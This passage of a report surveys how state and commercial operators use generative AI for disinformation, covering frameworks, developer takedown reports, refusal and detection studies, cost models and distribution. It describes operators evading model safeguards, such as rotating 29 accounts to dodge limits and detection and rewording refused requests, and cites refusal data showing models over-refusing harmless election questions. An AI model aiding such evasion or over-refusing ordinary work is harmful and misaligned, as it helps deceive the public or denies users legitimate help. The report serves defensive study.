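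The simplest scheme, proposed by the researcher Camille François in 2019, divides a campaign into actors, behaviour and content ("ABC") rather than stages. Goldstein and colleagues used it to organise their forecasts, which included more propagandists (actors), cheaper testing of messages across platforms (behaviour) and less repetitive text (content). The scheme also helps a platform decide on its grounds for removing a post. The post may come from a banned organisation, arrive through fake accounts or make a false claim, and the platform needs different evidence in each case.

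| Scheme | What it divides | What it is for | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage pipeline of Goldstein and colleagues | What a propagandist needs to use a language model | Matching defences to developers, platforms and schools | Choosing targets and setting up accounts |
| DISARM | Actions of attackers and defenders, in phases, tactics and techniques | Tagging incidents and sharing the records | Severity |
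| Online Operations Kill Chain | The life of an operation, in ten phases | Analysing and comparing takedowns | Effect on the audience |
| Actors, behaviour, content | Who is acting, how, and with what material | Quick sorting and choosing grounds for action | Order in time |

### Tagging with a language model

Tagging by hand is slow, which is one reason *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) doubted that tools such as DISINFOX could work on a large scale. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Fernandez Toledano and colleagues (2026) gave much of the work to an AI agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent studies a dataset in 15 rounds. In the first, it only collects basic statistics. In each later round, it chooses a DISARM technique, predicts what the data should look like if someone used it, then writes and runs a query to check.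 For flooding, it might predict that comments cluster at certain hours. It splits its findings into single claims, at most three per round.

The system then tests each claim against labels that mark which accounts belonged to the operation. Suppose that *a* operation accounts and *b* ordinary accounts match a claim, while *c* operation accounts and *d* ordinary ones do not. The odds ratio is

OR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d)

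A claim passes if it has a clear threshold, an odds ratio of at least 3 and a statistically significant result. A technique passes if at least one of its claims does.

Tseng and colleagues ran the agent on two real campaigns. The first dataset contained 595,814 comments on Moldovan Telegram channels from around the 2025 election. Investigators had verified 584 of its 30,297 accounts as bots in a Russian operation. The second contained posts on X about Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident whom Chinese state-backed accounts had attacked. Half of the techniques passed overall, with 9 of 14 passing on Telegram and 5 of 14 on X. Only 24 of the 84 single claims passed (28.6%). The 15 rounds took about 35 minutes of computing time and cost $11.40.

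These percentages do not measure how accurately the agent tags, because the study did not compare its choice of DISARM codes with an expert's. A pass means only that a pattern is more common among the operation's accounts. The threshold is also low for identifying individual bots. Bots made up only 1.9% of the Telegram accounts, so an uncommon pattern could have an odds ratio of 3 even if about 17 of every 18 accounts that showed it belonged to ordinary users. The X data has the opposite problem, because 80% of its accounts belonged to the operation. That makes it less impressive that the operation owned 97% of the accounts in a burst the agent noticed from August 2018.

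On Telegram, the agent found more than 30 probable bots that the human investigators had missed. But it overlooked signs that the investigators had used, such as accounts that kept posting the same links to AI-generated videos. On X, it did not detect pairs of accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other. Tseng and colleagues recommend it as an aid to analysts, who would still make the final decision about each account.

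### Planning that never appears in a post

Like most outside investigators, the agent worked only with what the operators had published. That material doesn't show much of a campaign's planning, which an AI developer may see, as in the Malaysian case. In the same September 2026 report, Anthropic described case GTG-34001, in which it removed three accounts whose users worked within or on behalf of Iranian state propaganda institutions. One belonged to the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which has a network of cultural attachés. The second served a "cognitive warfare" command room in a seminary in Mashhad, and the third was linked to the Bina Cultural Observatory.

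The operations used Claude to write campaign plans, doctrine manuals and target databases, and to design systems of fake personas. Documents with official ICCO branding set out a nine-part foreign influence programme and a complete organisational plan for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Other material covered early warnings and the timing of amplification. An ICCO user wrote that the attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director" of the narratives. The operations also produced content in six languages and made some of it look like the work of foreign writers or independent news sources. During the 2026 US–Israel–Iran war, they attributed false claims to Western research institutions, including RAND and Brookings.

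A defender who examines only content would miss much of this work. Nobody posts an operating manual, so neither fact-checkers nor software that looks for AI-written posts will find it. In DISARM's terms, Claude was already involved in the Plan and Prepare phases. Anthropic intervened at the stage Goldstein and colleagues call model access, although they mainly imagined propagandists using models to write text for the public.

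It is harder to tell how much difference Claude made. Anthropic thinks the planning would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office, but these state institutions already had staff. The Mashhad command room ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists, who repackaged public reports from Iran's security services. Claude may therefore have mainly saved them time rather than given them a new ability. Anthropic saw some of the content on Iranian channels and rated the case 3 on the Breakout Scale, but that rating does not show whether better planning helped the content spread.

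The evidence for who was responsible is relatively strong. The users tried to hide their identities with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but they repeatedly named their institutions and roles while talking to Claude, and public sources corroborated who they were. Defenders cannot count on other planners being this careless or choosing a hosted model.

### Evidence from readers

*Interrupting the Chain*, by Loth and colleagues, divides a campaign into five stages: reconnaissance (profiling targets), weaponization (creating content), delivery (spreading it), exploitation (affecting readers' thinking) and post-exploitation (avoiding attribution). Operators' plans matter only if the content affects somebody, so the study also attaches measurements of human perception to these stages so that defenders can see where readers are vulnerable.

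In the experiment, 504 people made 2,438 judgements of short news texts. Seven language models had written some of the texts, in four languages, and others came from news outlets and databases of known fake news. Participants used sliders to rate whether a human or a machine had written each text, whether it was real or fake, and how well they knew the topic.

People who were more familiar with fake news were somewhat more suspicious that a machine had written a text (a correlation of 0.20) but hardly more accurate (a correlation below 0.12). Loth and colleagues assign this result to the reconnaissance stage, because an attacker might look for people whose confidence exceeds their skill. For the weaponization stage, they report that participants recognised 58.6% of false AI-written texts as machine-written but only 44.6% of true ones, which is worse than guessing. This suggests how an outlet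 such as Malaysia Pulse might build a reputation with rewritten genuine news before publishing anything false.

Participants who took 34 seconds or less to judge whether a text was real or fake were right 67.3% of the time, compared with 74.1% for those who took longer. Loth and colleagues connect this with delivery and suggest that platforms could ask users to pause before resharing. The experiment did not test such a pause, and the slower participants may simply have been more careful.

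The most striking result, on exploitation, is that accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% in a participant's first ten judgements to 60.9% in judgements 21 to 30, while accuracy at recognising AI authorship stayed at about 56%. If this is right, an attacker could gain from volume alone by tiring readers out. However, participants averaged fewer than five judgements each, so fewer than 100 of the 504 can have reached a twenty-first, and those who continued may have differed from those who stopped. Loth and colleagues call the finding exploratory and plan to analyse each person's results over time.

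The link between these findings and the five stages is loose. Every measurement comes from people reading texts in an experiment, which is closest to the exploitation stage. The researchers did not simulate an attacker choosing targets or texts spreading between users. They acknowledge that the mapping is interpretive and that their evidence for delivery and post-exploitation is only indirect. The models are also old (the most capable is GPT-4o), so readers would probably find current AI text harder to recognise. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people judge news than about where a campaign is easiest to stop.

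### Campaigns that loop, and defences nobody has compared

Campaigns also rarely move neatly from one stage to the next. Chung, Chaddha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* that campaigns run in feedback loops. Their survey uses a circular model with five parts: context (such as existing divisions in society), causes (the actors and their motives), content, the cycle of amplification, and consequences. The consequences of one false story change the context for the next. The Moldovan bots illustrate part of this. According to Tseng and colleagues, the operation appears to have moved over about a year from highly repetitive comments to more varied, AI-generated ones. Its operators must have been preparing new material while older messages were still circulating.

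Loth and colleagues accept that stages overlap, repeat and run in parallel. They describe their chain as a "taxonomy for intervention", a way to sort possible defences, and make no claim about the order of events. The DISARM Foundation similarly says it created its phases to group tactics and check that it had not missed anything. DISARM's Assess phase also allows for a loop, since its results feed into later plans. The objection that stages overlap applies least to the pipeline of Goldstein and colleagues, which is really a list of requirements. Operators can write, post and revise in any order, but they need a model and a way to publish throughout.

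Even so, accepting the objection weakens the main attraction of a kill chain. If operators can replace whatever a defender removes while the rest of the campaign continues, blocking one stage may only slow them down. Colley gives the example of Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that imitated Western news sites and continued on a large scale after major takedowns. The circular model represents this more realistically, but it gives defenders less to act on, because repairing social divisions is much harder for a government than closing a fake account is for a platform.

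Choosing between defences is harder, because a catalogue of responses contains no evidence about which ones work. Colley doubts that defenders can match each hostile activity in DISARM with a suitable response. Security teams can often counter malicious code with a specific piece of code, but removing an influencer who sympathises with a foreign state may look sensible in one situation and cause a partisan outcry in another. The DISARM Foundation describes Blue as less mature than Red.

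One proposed solution is to test the catalogue's responses on simulated users. *Large-Language-Model-Powered Agent-Based Framework for Misinformation and Disinformation Research* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 simulates people who see a false claim about voting fraud. In the simulation, a fact-check and a warning banner removed an adult's uncertainty and a teenager's doubts. Such trials are inexpensive and don't require a platform's cooperation, but GPT-4's simulated reactions are poor evidence of how real people react.

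Goldstein and colleagues rely on judgement instead. A defender using their four tests must consider drawbacks as well as benefits, but the estimates of impact are largely informed opinion. Colley lists eleven contextual factors, including the law, national strategy and the risk of escalation, and also concludes that the choice will always be partly subjective.

Shared records could eventually provide better evidence. If analysts recorded the response to each incident and what happened afterwards, alongside the attackers' techniques, researchers could compare similar campaigns that met different defences. But defenders are likely to respond most forcefully to the campaigns that worry them most, so a strong defence could look ineffective because it had faced the most capable attackers.

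## Producing false text, images, audio and video

Generative models can now produce most of the material a disinformation campaign needs once it has chosen its targets. How much this helps an operator depends mainly on how many of the drafts are usable and how long a person takes to check them.

### From a talking point to a finished item

The operator usually starts with either a claim that the sponsor wants people to hear or a news story that can be slanted to support it. The operator gives this material to a model with instructions about tone, length and audience, and a person or a program picks which drafts to use. Other models may then translate the text, illustrate it or read it aloud. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, list rewriting, translation and tailoring to particular audiences as kinds of misuse alongside fabrication.

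Much of the work described in Anthropic's September 2026 report was rewriting. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to turn pro-Russian, anti-French talking points into scripts and posts for a local radio station. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, had Claude rewrite real journalists' stories for a network of invented news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The rewrites sometimes slanted one story in opposite political directions for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. An employee of a Russian state-owned outlet used Claude to turn newswire reports into captions, tickers and voice-over scripts for live television.

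People still made the important choices in these operations. In one case linked to Russian state media, Claude wrote a fairly careful draft that marked certain claims as unverified. The draft became disinformation during editing, when the operator told Claude to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed.

### Which requests models refuse

A request for disinformation often looks like a request for ordinary writing. A post complaining about a politician in the voice of an angry resident could be fiction, satire or part of a real campaign. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams et al., 2025) tested how models respond to 2,200 requests built around British elections. Half concerned voting rules, including a false election date, and the other half concerned members of parliament and mostly involved false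 accusations. The requests covered the opening of a news article, a biography for a social media account, a post reacting to the news and a reply agreeing with the post.

Of 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of the requests in either half. Williams and colleagues did not try to get around the refusals. Most of the evasive or incoherent answers came from the five oldest models, which probably could not follow the instructions well enough.

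The three models that refused most were more likely to refuse a request for a right-wing voice than a left-wing one, and more likely to refuse requests targeting Labour politicians than Conservatives. Models that refused the malicious requests generally refused some harmless election questions too. Williams and colleagues think developers have a better chance of catching an operation by its pattern of use. They don't argue that a model should refuse every request in their test, since many look innocent on their own.

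All 13 models are now old, and newer tests have produced mixed results. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* reports simulated attacks on eight leading models, with vulnerability scores from 5.75% to 80%. An average would be a poor measure of the threat, because an attacker can choose a compliant model.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, found much better behaviour. In June 2026 they asked six current models leading questions based on false or disputed election claims. No model affirmed the claims in more than 4% of its English answers (two out of 50). Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash were less firm than the others, giving ambiguous answers 22% and 18% of the time, respectively. But the study tested only what a misinformed voter would hear, and a model that corrects a voter's mistake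 about ballot drop boxes may still write a post for a character who believes it.

Refusals sometimes stop the worst requests. The operator in Bangui wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. The operator then attributed the material to anonymous sources, which was probably less dangerous for those people but still served the campaign.

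### Whether readers notice

Williams and colleagues also showed the output to 2,340 people in the UK. Each participant saw short texts from one model mixed with an equal number written by humans, and tried to tell them apart. For nine of the 13 models, participants mistook the output for human writing more than half the time. The two most convincing models, Meta's Llama 3 (62%) and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro (59%), passed as human more often than the human-written texts did. Education and gender made no significant difference to how often people were fooled.

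The models did worst on the local voting story, where readers judged 44% of the models' texts to be human-written, compared with 53% for accusations against a politician in a left-wing voice. Repetition was one clue, as models that varied their wording more seemed more human. Participants read 15 items from the same model together, which made repetition easier to notice than in a normal feed, where the items would be scattered among other people's posts. But the texts were very short (the news articles were two sentences long), and a long article might give readers more clues.

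*The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) explains that copy-and-paste campaigns exploit the illusory truth effect, the tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. Campaigns that use AI-reworded copies, called AIPasta, still benefit from this effect. The remaining clues that a text is AI-generated are mostly accidental, such as a model's note to its user left in a published article, or chatbot formatting that nobody removed.

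### Pictures, voices and video

Image generators also no longer produce many of the visible faults that gave away fake portraits a few years ago. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly 62% of the time. It describes this as near chance, which is slightly too strong, since guessing would give 50%. At that rate, someone checking pictures by eye would still miss more than a third of the fakes. Participants in such a study also know that some of the pictures are fake, which users scrolling through a feed generally do not.

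A small set of reference photographs is now enough to keep one person's face consistent across many generated pictures. This helps an operator who wants a series of images of the same politician or invented reporter. However, many misleading pictures need no generator. Loth and colleagues note in *Industrialized Deception* that a common method is to put a false story beside a genuine photograph. Examining the photograph for signs of AI would find nothing wrong, so a checker would have to find out where and when it was taken.

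Zhang and colleagues point to VALL-E, a system that can imitate a speaker's voice from three seconds of audio. Nearly every politician has published far more than that. High-quality synthetic speech also causes error rates of up to 23% in software that verifies people by voice. A fake recording may be harder to judge than a fake video because the listener has no face to compare with the sound.

Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora can produce realistic clips that stay consistent from frame to frame. Loth and colleagues report that the most reliable remaining sign of a fake is a mismatch between picture and sound, such as lips slightly out of step with the speech or a soundtrack that does not suit the scene. Software can measure a small delay between lips and speech, but a person watching on a phone could easily miss it, and the check does not work on a clip narrated off screen. Zhang and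 colleagues give a human recognition rate only for images, so there is weaker evidence that people cannot recognise fake voices and video.

### The cost of a usable post

Human propagandists are already cheap. CSET's *How Much Money Could Large Language Models Save Propagandists* notes that some AI researchers therefore thought the threat was exaggerated and doubted that models would save any money. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) calculated the costs for short social media posts, assuming a person checks each draft before it goes out.

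In a simplified version, writing a post by hand costs *h* and checking a machine's draft costs *r*. If a share *p* of the drafts is usable, a reviewer has to check 1/*p* drafts on average to get one good post. The model saves money when

r / p < h

which is the same as saying that *p* must be greater than *r*/*h*. If checking costs a quarter as much as writing, the model breaks even when 25% of its drafts are usable. The table takes *h* as $0.44, the average in Musser's estimates, and *r* as $0.11.

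| Share of drafts usable | Drafts checked per usable post | Cost per usable post | Saving compared with writing by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $1.10 | None: costs 2.5 times as much |
| 25% | 4 | $0.44 | Break-even |
| 50% | 2 | $0.22 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.33 | $0.15 | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | $0.11 | 75% |

Improving a model saves the most money when little of its output is usable. Going from 25% to 50% usable halves the cost, while going from 75% to 100% saves only another four cents. Even a mediocre model is therefore worth using, with little more to gain from a perfect one.

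Musser calculates the cost of writing a post as *w*/*L*, the hourly wage divided by the number of posts a person writes in an hour. Checking a draft costs *w*/(*αL*) + *IC*, where *α* is how many times faster a person can check a draft than write a post and *IC* is the cost of running the model. Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and a rate of 5 to 25 posts an hour from reports on Russian operations, and estimated an *α* between 2 and 10 from studies of programmers who use AI. Across 10,000 random combinations from these ranges, the break-even share of usable drafts averaged 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. With 75% of drafts usable, the average saving was just over two thirds, or about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. That total is very uncertain, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

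Over Musser's ranges, the reviewer's time alone puts the average break-even at about 20%, and the cost of running the model adds roughly four percentage points. That running cost has since fallen to almost nothing. Musser allowed up to 2.4 cents a post, whereas Zhang and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million input tokens. Output costs more, but even at ten times that price a 40-token post would cost 0.03 cents. Cheaper models have therefore made little difference to a team that checks every post, because it mostly pays for wages.

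Better models help more, because they raise the share of usable drafts (*p*) and the drafts take less time to check. Musser did not measure *p* for any particular model. If readers already mistook many short texts from 2024 models for human writing, *p* is probably well above break-even for simple posts today. Occasional refusals reduce the saving only slightly. If a model with 75% usable drafts began to refuse one request in ten, *p* would fall to 67.5% and the saving would fall from 67% to 63%.

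Generating news articles with a language model saves less money if a person has to check each draft. Williams and colleagues estimate that ten articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a Chinese content service and $0.30 from Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the Gemini figure leaves out human review. If checking a draft cost a quarter of what the service charges to write an article, and three quarters of the drafts were usable, the monthly bill would be about $1,500.

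Musser also estimated how much a developer could reduce an operator's savings by banning misusers, assuming that each ban takes up half an hour to two hours of a worker's time. If the only alternative were writing by hand, an operator would give up a model with 75% usable drafts once the developer caught about 4% of the drafts. If an open-weight model that worked 90% as well were available, the operator would switch to it at around 0.2%, and monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of 10 million posts. The second case is closer to the present, now that good open-weight models are easy to download. Training a private model from scratch would almost never save money, since an operator would need about 410 million posts to recover the cost.

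These figures cover only writing. Musser points out that maintaining a network of fake accounts often costs more than the content, so a large saving on text may be a small part of an operation's total cost. If writing took a fifth of the budget, for example, saving two thirds of it would cut the total by about 13%. The wage figures come almost entirely from Russia, and checking computer code is only roughly similar to checking propaganda. The figures also omit improvements in quality, which may be the main benefit for operators who write the target language badly.

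### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was part of a Russian influence operation and posed as an American news site with invented journalists. *Generative propaganda: Evidence of AI's impact from a state-backed disinformation campaign* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, largely from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date, its stories still matched articles published elsewhere, often by Fox News or Russian state media, but the wording was new. One of the first reworded stories included a line stating that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

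Wack and colleagues found that the site then published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had before a slump in the two months preceding the change. A model also seems to have helped choose the stories. Stray notes in the published text contained importance scores, including 75 for a Fox News report about the US tax authority. Other notes contained instructions, such as to favour Republicans and be cynical about American support for Ukraine. These notes are stronger evidence of AI use than any feature of style, but they appeared in only a small number of the articles.

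Wack and colleagues also report that the site's content became broader. Their measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it averages the mix of topics within each article, so it is only indirect evidence about the site as a whole. The wider range of sources is more convincing evidence of broader content. With a model, the operators could translate Russian reports and give mainstream stories the desired slant, whereas copying had limited them to outlets that already shared that slant.

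To see whether quality suffered, the researchers had 880 American adults read articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The copied ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. Writers at other outlets wrote the copied articles. The survey therefore suggests that a 2023 model could rewrite existing propaganda without noticeably weakening it, but not that it could invent equally good propaganda.

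DC Weekly also departs from Musser's assumptions. Its operators can hardly have adopted AI to save money on writers, because copying an article costs almost nothing. AI let them control an article's slant and produce text that a search engine could not trace to its source. Other things may have changed inside the operation at the same time, as Wack and colleagues acknowledge, and one site can't show what is typical.

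The machine-written articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working newspaper. Its purpose was to publish a few carefully invented stories, including one that Ukraine's President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story. Its success is little evidence of how useful it is to publish machine-written articles in large numbers.

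### Batch production by one person

An operator in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh used AI for nearly the whole process of producing false news. In a case labelled GTG-54006, Anthropic found that this person had written a program that prompted Claude to invent Bengali-language news in batches of 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions. The operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid usage limits and detection.

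The stories supported the Awami League, which lost power in the 2024 uprising, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents or wanting Taliban-style rule. The operator aimed them at rural party supporters with limited literacy and wanted them simple enough for "even village people" to follow. Because this audience might struggle to read the text, the operator's system turned it into audio and video. A second program scheduled uploads to YouTube up to a month ahead. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for any of this.

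After setup, the system ran with little human supervision. In the cost model, the operator had cut *r* to little more than the price of running the software and accepted that some poor items would go out. This is reasonable for someone who wants a constant stream of videos and has no reputation to protect. It would suit DC Weekly less well, since a stray note could expose the whole site.

Generating the text probably saved only a modest amount of money. At Musser's average of $0.44 an item, 1,500 headlines would have cost about $660 to write by hand, and wages in rural Bangladesh may be lower. More importantly, one person could produce the stories, pictures, narration and video without hiring anyone who might talk about the operation.

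Claude could not generate images, so the operator probably took the descriptions to another company's model. Anthropic could see the invented stories but not the images, while the other company may have seen only requests for illustrations that looked harmless. Anthropic later found videos matching the output on several Bangladesh-focused channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience.

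## Fake outlets, fake people and automated accounts

The operator in Gaibandha had automated everything up to the upload, but the videos still needed viewers. Generative models have so far helped much less with getting content in front of people than with producing it.

### Seven posts from one request

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that OpenAI named "Fish Food", which had links to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. ChatGPT wrote seven tweets in response to a single request from the operation's main user, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Because the tweets came from the same request, they allow an unusually direct comparison of reach between accounts. The most-viewed tweet drew over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed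 drew 57 on an account with 827 followers.

OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the text. The comparison is useful because the model, topic and instructions were the same for every tweet, which rarely happens outside a laboratory. But it covers only six tweets, and their wording differed. Followers also don't explain the whole gap, since the larger account had about 725 times as many followers as the smaller one but got more than 2,600 times as many views. X's ranking system, more active followers or better wording could account for the rest.

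An operator can generate seven more tweets at almost no cost, but no model can supply another account with 600,000 followers. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase an operation's output and improve its translations, but that operators without a credible way to distribute the content were "going to struggle getting it across".

Rybar's sales material suggests what such distribution costs. The same user had ChatGPT translate a list of services for clients, which included running X and Telegram accounts, placing paid articles in French-language media and providing a network of amplifiers. The user's most ambitious plan for Africa had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. At Musser's average of $0.44 a post, that would pay for about 1.4 million human-written posts. Some of the plans also involved recruiting local agents and organising large events. OpenAI found no sign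 that anyone had carried them out.

### What an account needs

A new account can publish immediately, but hardly anyone will see its posts. The operator can try to build a following, buy an account that already has one, or get real people to pass the message on.

Building a following is slow even when a model writes the posts. In an operation OpenAI called "Trolling Stone", people in several countries defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Their instructions required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and ChatGPT could easily supply that much text. But the operation's Facebook pages, which posed as Argentine news outlets, typically had a few hundred followers, and most posts got fewer than ten reactions. Facebook also displayed the page administrators' locations, which included Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan.

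Some operators seem to buy accounts instead of creating them. "Kenya Watchtower", a Facebook page from a different operation, was originally called "Farmtown5", so OpenAI thinks the operators acquired it from a supplier. Buying a page saves time, but the page's history may expose it.

Platforms also remove accounts, which then lose any followers they had. One ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement described an organisation with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. Its targets included the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against her, which apparently went ahead anyway. By the user's count, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Among the posts OpenAI could still find, no YouTube video had more than four views and no meme on the art site Pixiv had more than 108, though posts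 that platforms had already deleted may have had more.

Models can handle some of the routine work of running fake accounts. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. Such code saves staff time but doesn't attract an audience. The same operators also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who was already criticising the United States. This was an easier way to reach people because the influencer already had followers.

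### Seventy newsrooms and one operator

LKM Company, the French advertising agency that had Claude rewrite journalists' stories, built about 70 fake news sites to publish the results. Anthropic found that the agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 (case GTG-54002). The agency gave the sites invented reporters and paired each site with its own X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, posted comments and shared links. To a reader, each site would have looked like a local newsroom with staff and an active readership.

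The network's 8,913 articles averaged about 127 per site. Each article had three or four links to other pages on the same site, which were meant to raise the site's search ranking. Search is attractive to operators without followers because readers find the articles themselves. But most of the articles that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement, and it found no evidence that they had spread beyond the network's own accounts.

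Anthropic closed the operator's account before the network had time to build an audience, so the result doesn't prove that fake outlets fail. Still, the operation produced thousands of articles quickly but had no comparably fast way to gain readers.

Automation also made the network easier to trace. All the sites ran on shared infrastructure, which tied them to one operator. On 11 September 2025, several of them published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo (DRC) within three minutes of each other. Running each site separately would have hidden the connection better but lost much of the saving from automation.

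Anthropic believes that LKM changed its politics to suit whoever was paying, but could not confirm any customers. It cites 318 articles about the DRC, most of which supported the government, but these were less than 4% of the output. The fake followers are better evidence of a Congolese interest, because in the first weeks most of them had ties to the DRC.

### An institute with borrowed experts

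A real expert's name can lend more credibility than an invented reporter's, since anyone who looks it up will find a real career. The International Burke Institute (IBI), which described itself as an expert community in Israel, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users in Russia had been promoting the IBI. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, on migration policy, carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia.

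Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list also included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the US think tank where Brandt works, and that none of them had heard of the institute. The website named UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. The institute published an angry statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings, but did not address UNICEF's denial. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute, but could not establish how they were connected to the users in Russia.

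The subtitle of Brandt's article credits ChatGPT with helping to build the institute, which goes further than OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the website. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and for replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack. These replies typically ended by asking the users to follow the institute. Some of the website's text seems to be older-style machine translation, since it calls Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

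The operation attracted few readers. The institute's official accounts had few subscribers, although related Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Respected names may persuade people to trust a website, but the operators still have to attract visitors. Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated papers on genuine research-hosting sites, where academics already look for material.

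### Getting into real publications

The operators who placed their work in established outlets had more success. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian campaign, "Bogus Bylines", and a Russian one, "Dark Clark".

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of their articles between July 2025 and October 2026. That is six or seven a month, far less than LKM's output, but one of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

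This looks like further evidence that the channel matters more than the text, although the comparison is rougher than the one from "Fish Food". The articles were longer and more carefully written than the comments, and not all of an outlet's followers read every article. Some placements were also harder to get than others. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, but another posted in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can publish without review.

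AI probably helped with distribution in this case. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that it helped the Iranians produce writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which such an operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. Good writing matters more to an editor than it does on social media, where a post's reach depends largely on follower count. But editors can miss fake authors. In a separate, probably Russian operation, African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. His byline appears on more than 50 articles online.

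"Dark Clark" relied more on people. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, through an invented director named Mia Clark. They hired local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was their original work. OpenAI saw evidence linking the operation to Politology, a successor to the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations. Anthropic traced the operator in Bangui to the same organisation.

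The operators used ChatGPT largely for office work, such as reports to superiors and decisions about hiring and pay. They also had it write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but these were a small part of the workload. Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of the operation's false claims. 何 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 揭發俄羅斯伊朗假記者 AI 虛假身分滲透西方媒體* that one fake was a TikTok video claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine.

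The operation's most successful deception worked without a widely followed fake account. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported such an event at one school. A Polish outlet then covered the story, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI rated the operation 5 out of 6 for impact. The press coverage and the politician's response are firmer evidence than the operators' own reports, because OpenAI found that the operators had also taken credit for events they did not cause.

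### Broadcasters that already had an audience

Russian state media can publish AI-generated material without having to trick an editor. In case GTG-24015, Anthropic closed four accounts whose users had Claude prepare material for outlets such as Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and posts by opposition politicians into Russian-language articles. The articles appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, and a network of other outlets repeated them. A reader who checked one outlet against another would have found apparent confirmation of a story that had a single source.

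A contractor wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service and also supplied a Telegram channel that presented itself as independent. Sputnik has an audience, but it openly belongs to the Russian state, and people who distrust that state may not believe it. The Telegram channel let the contractor offer them the same views as local commentary.

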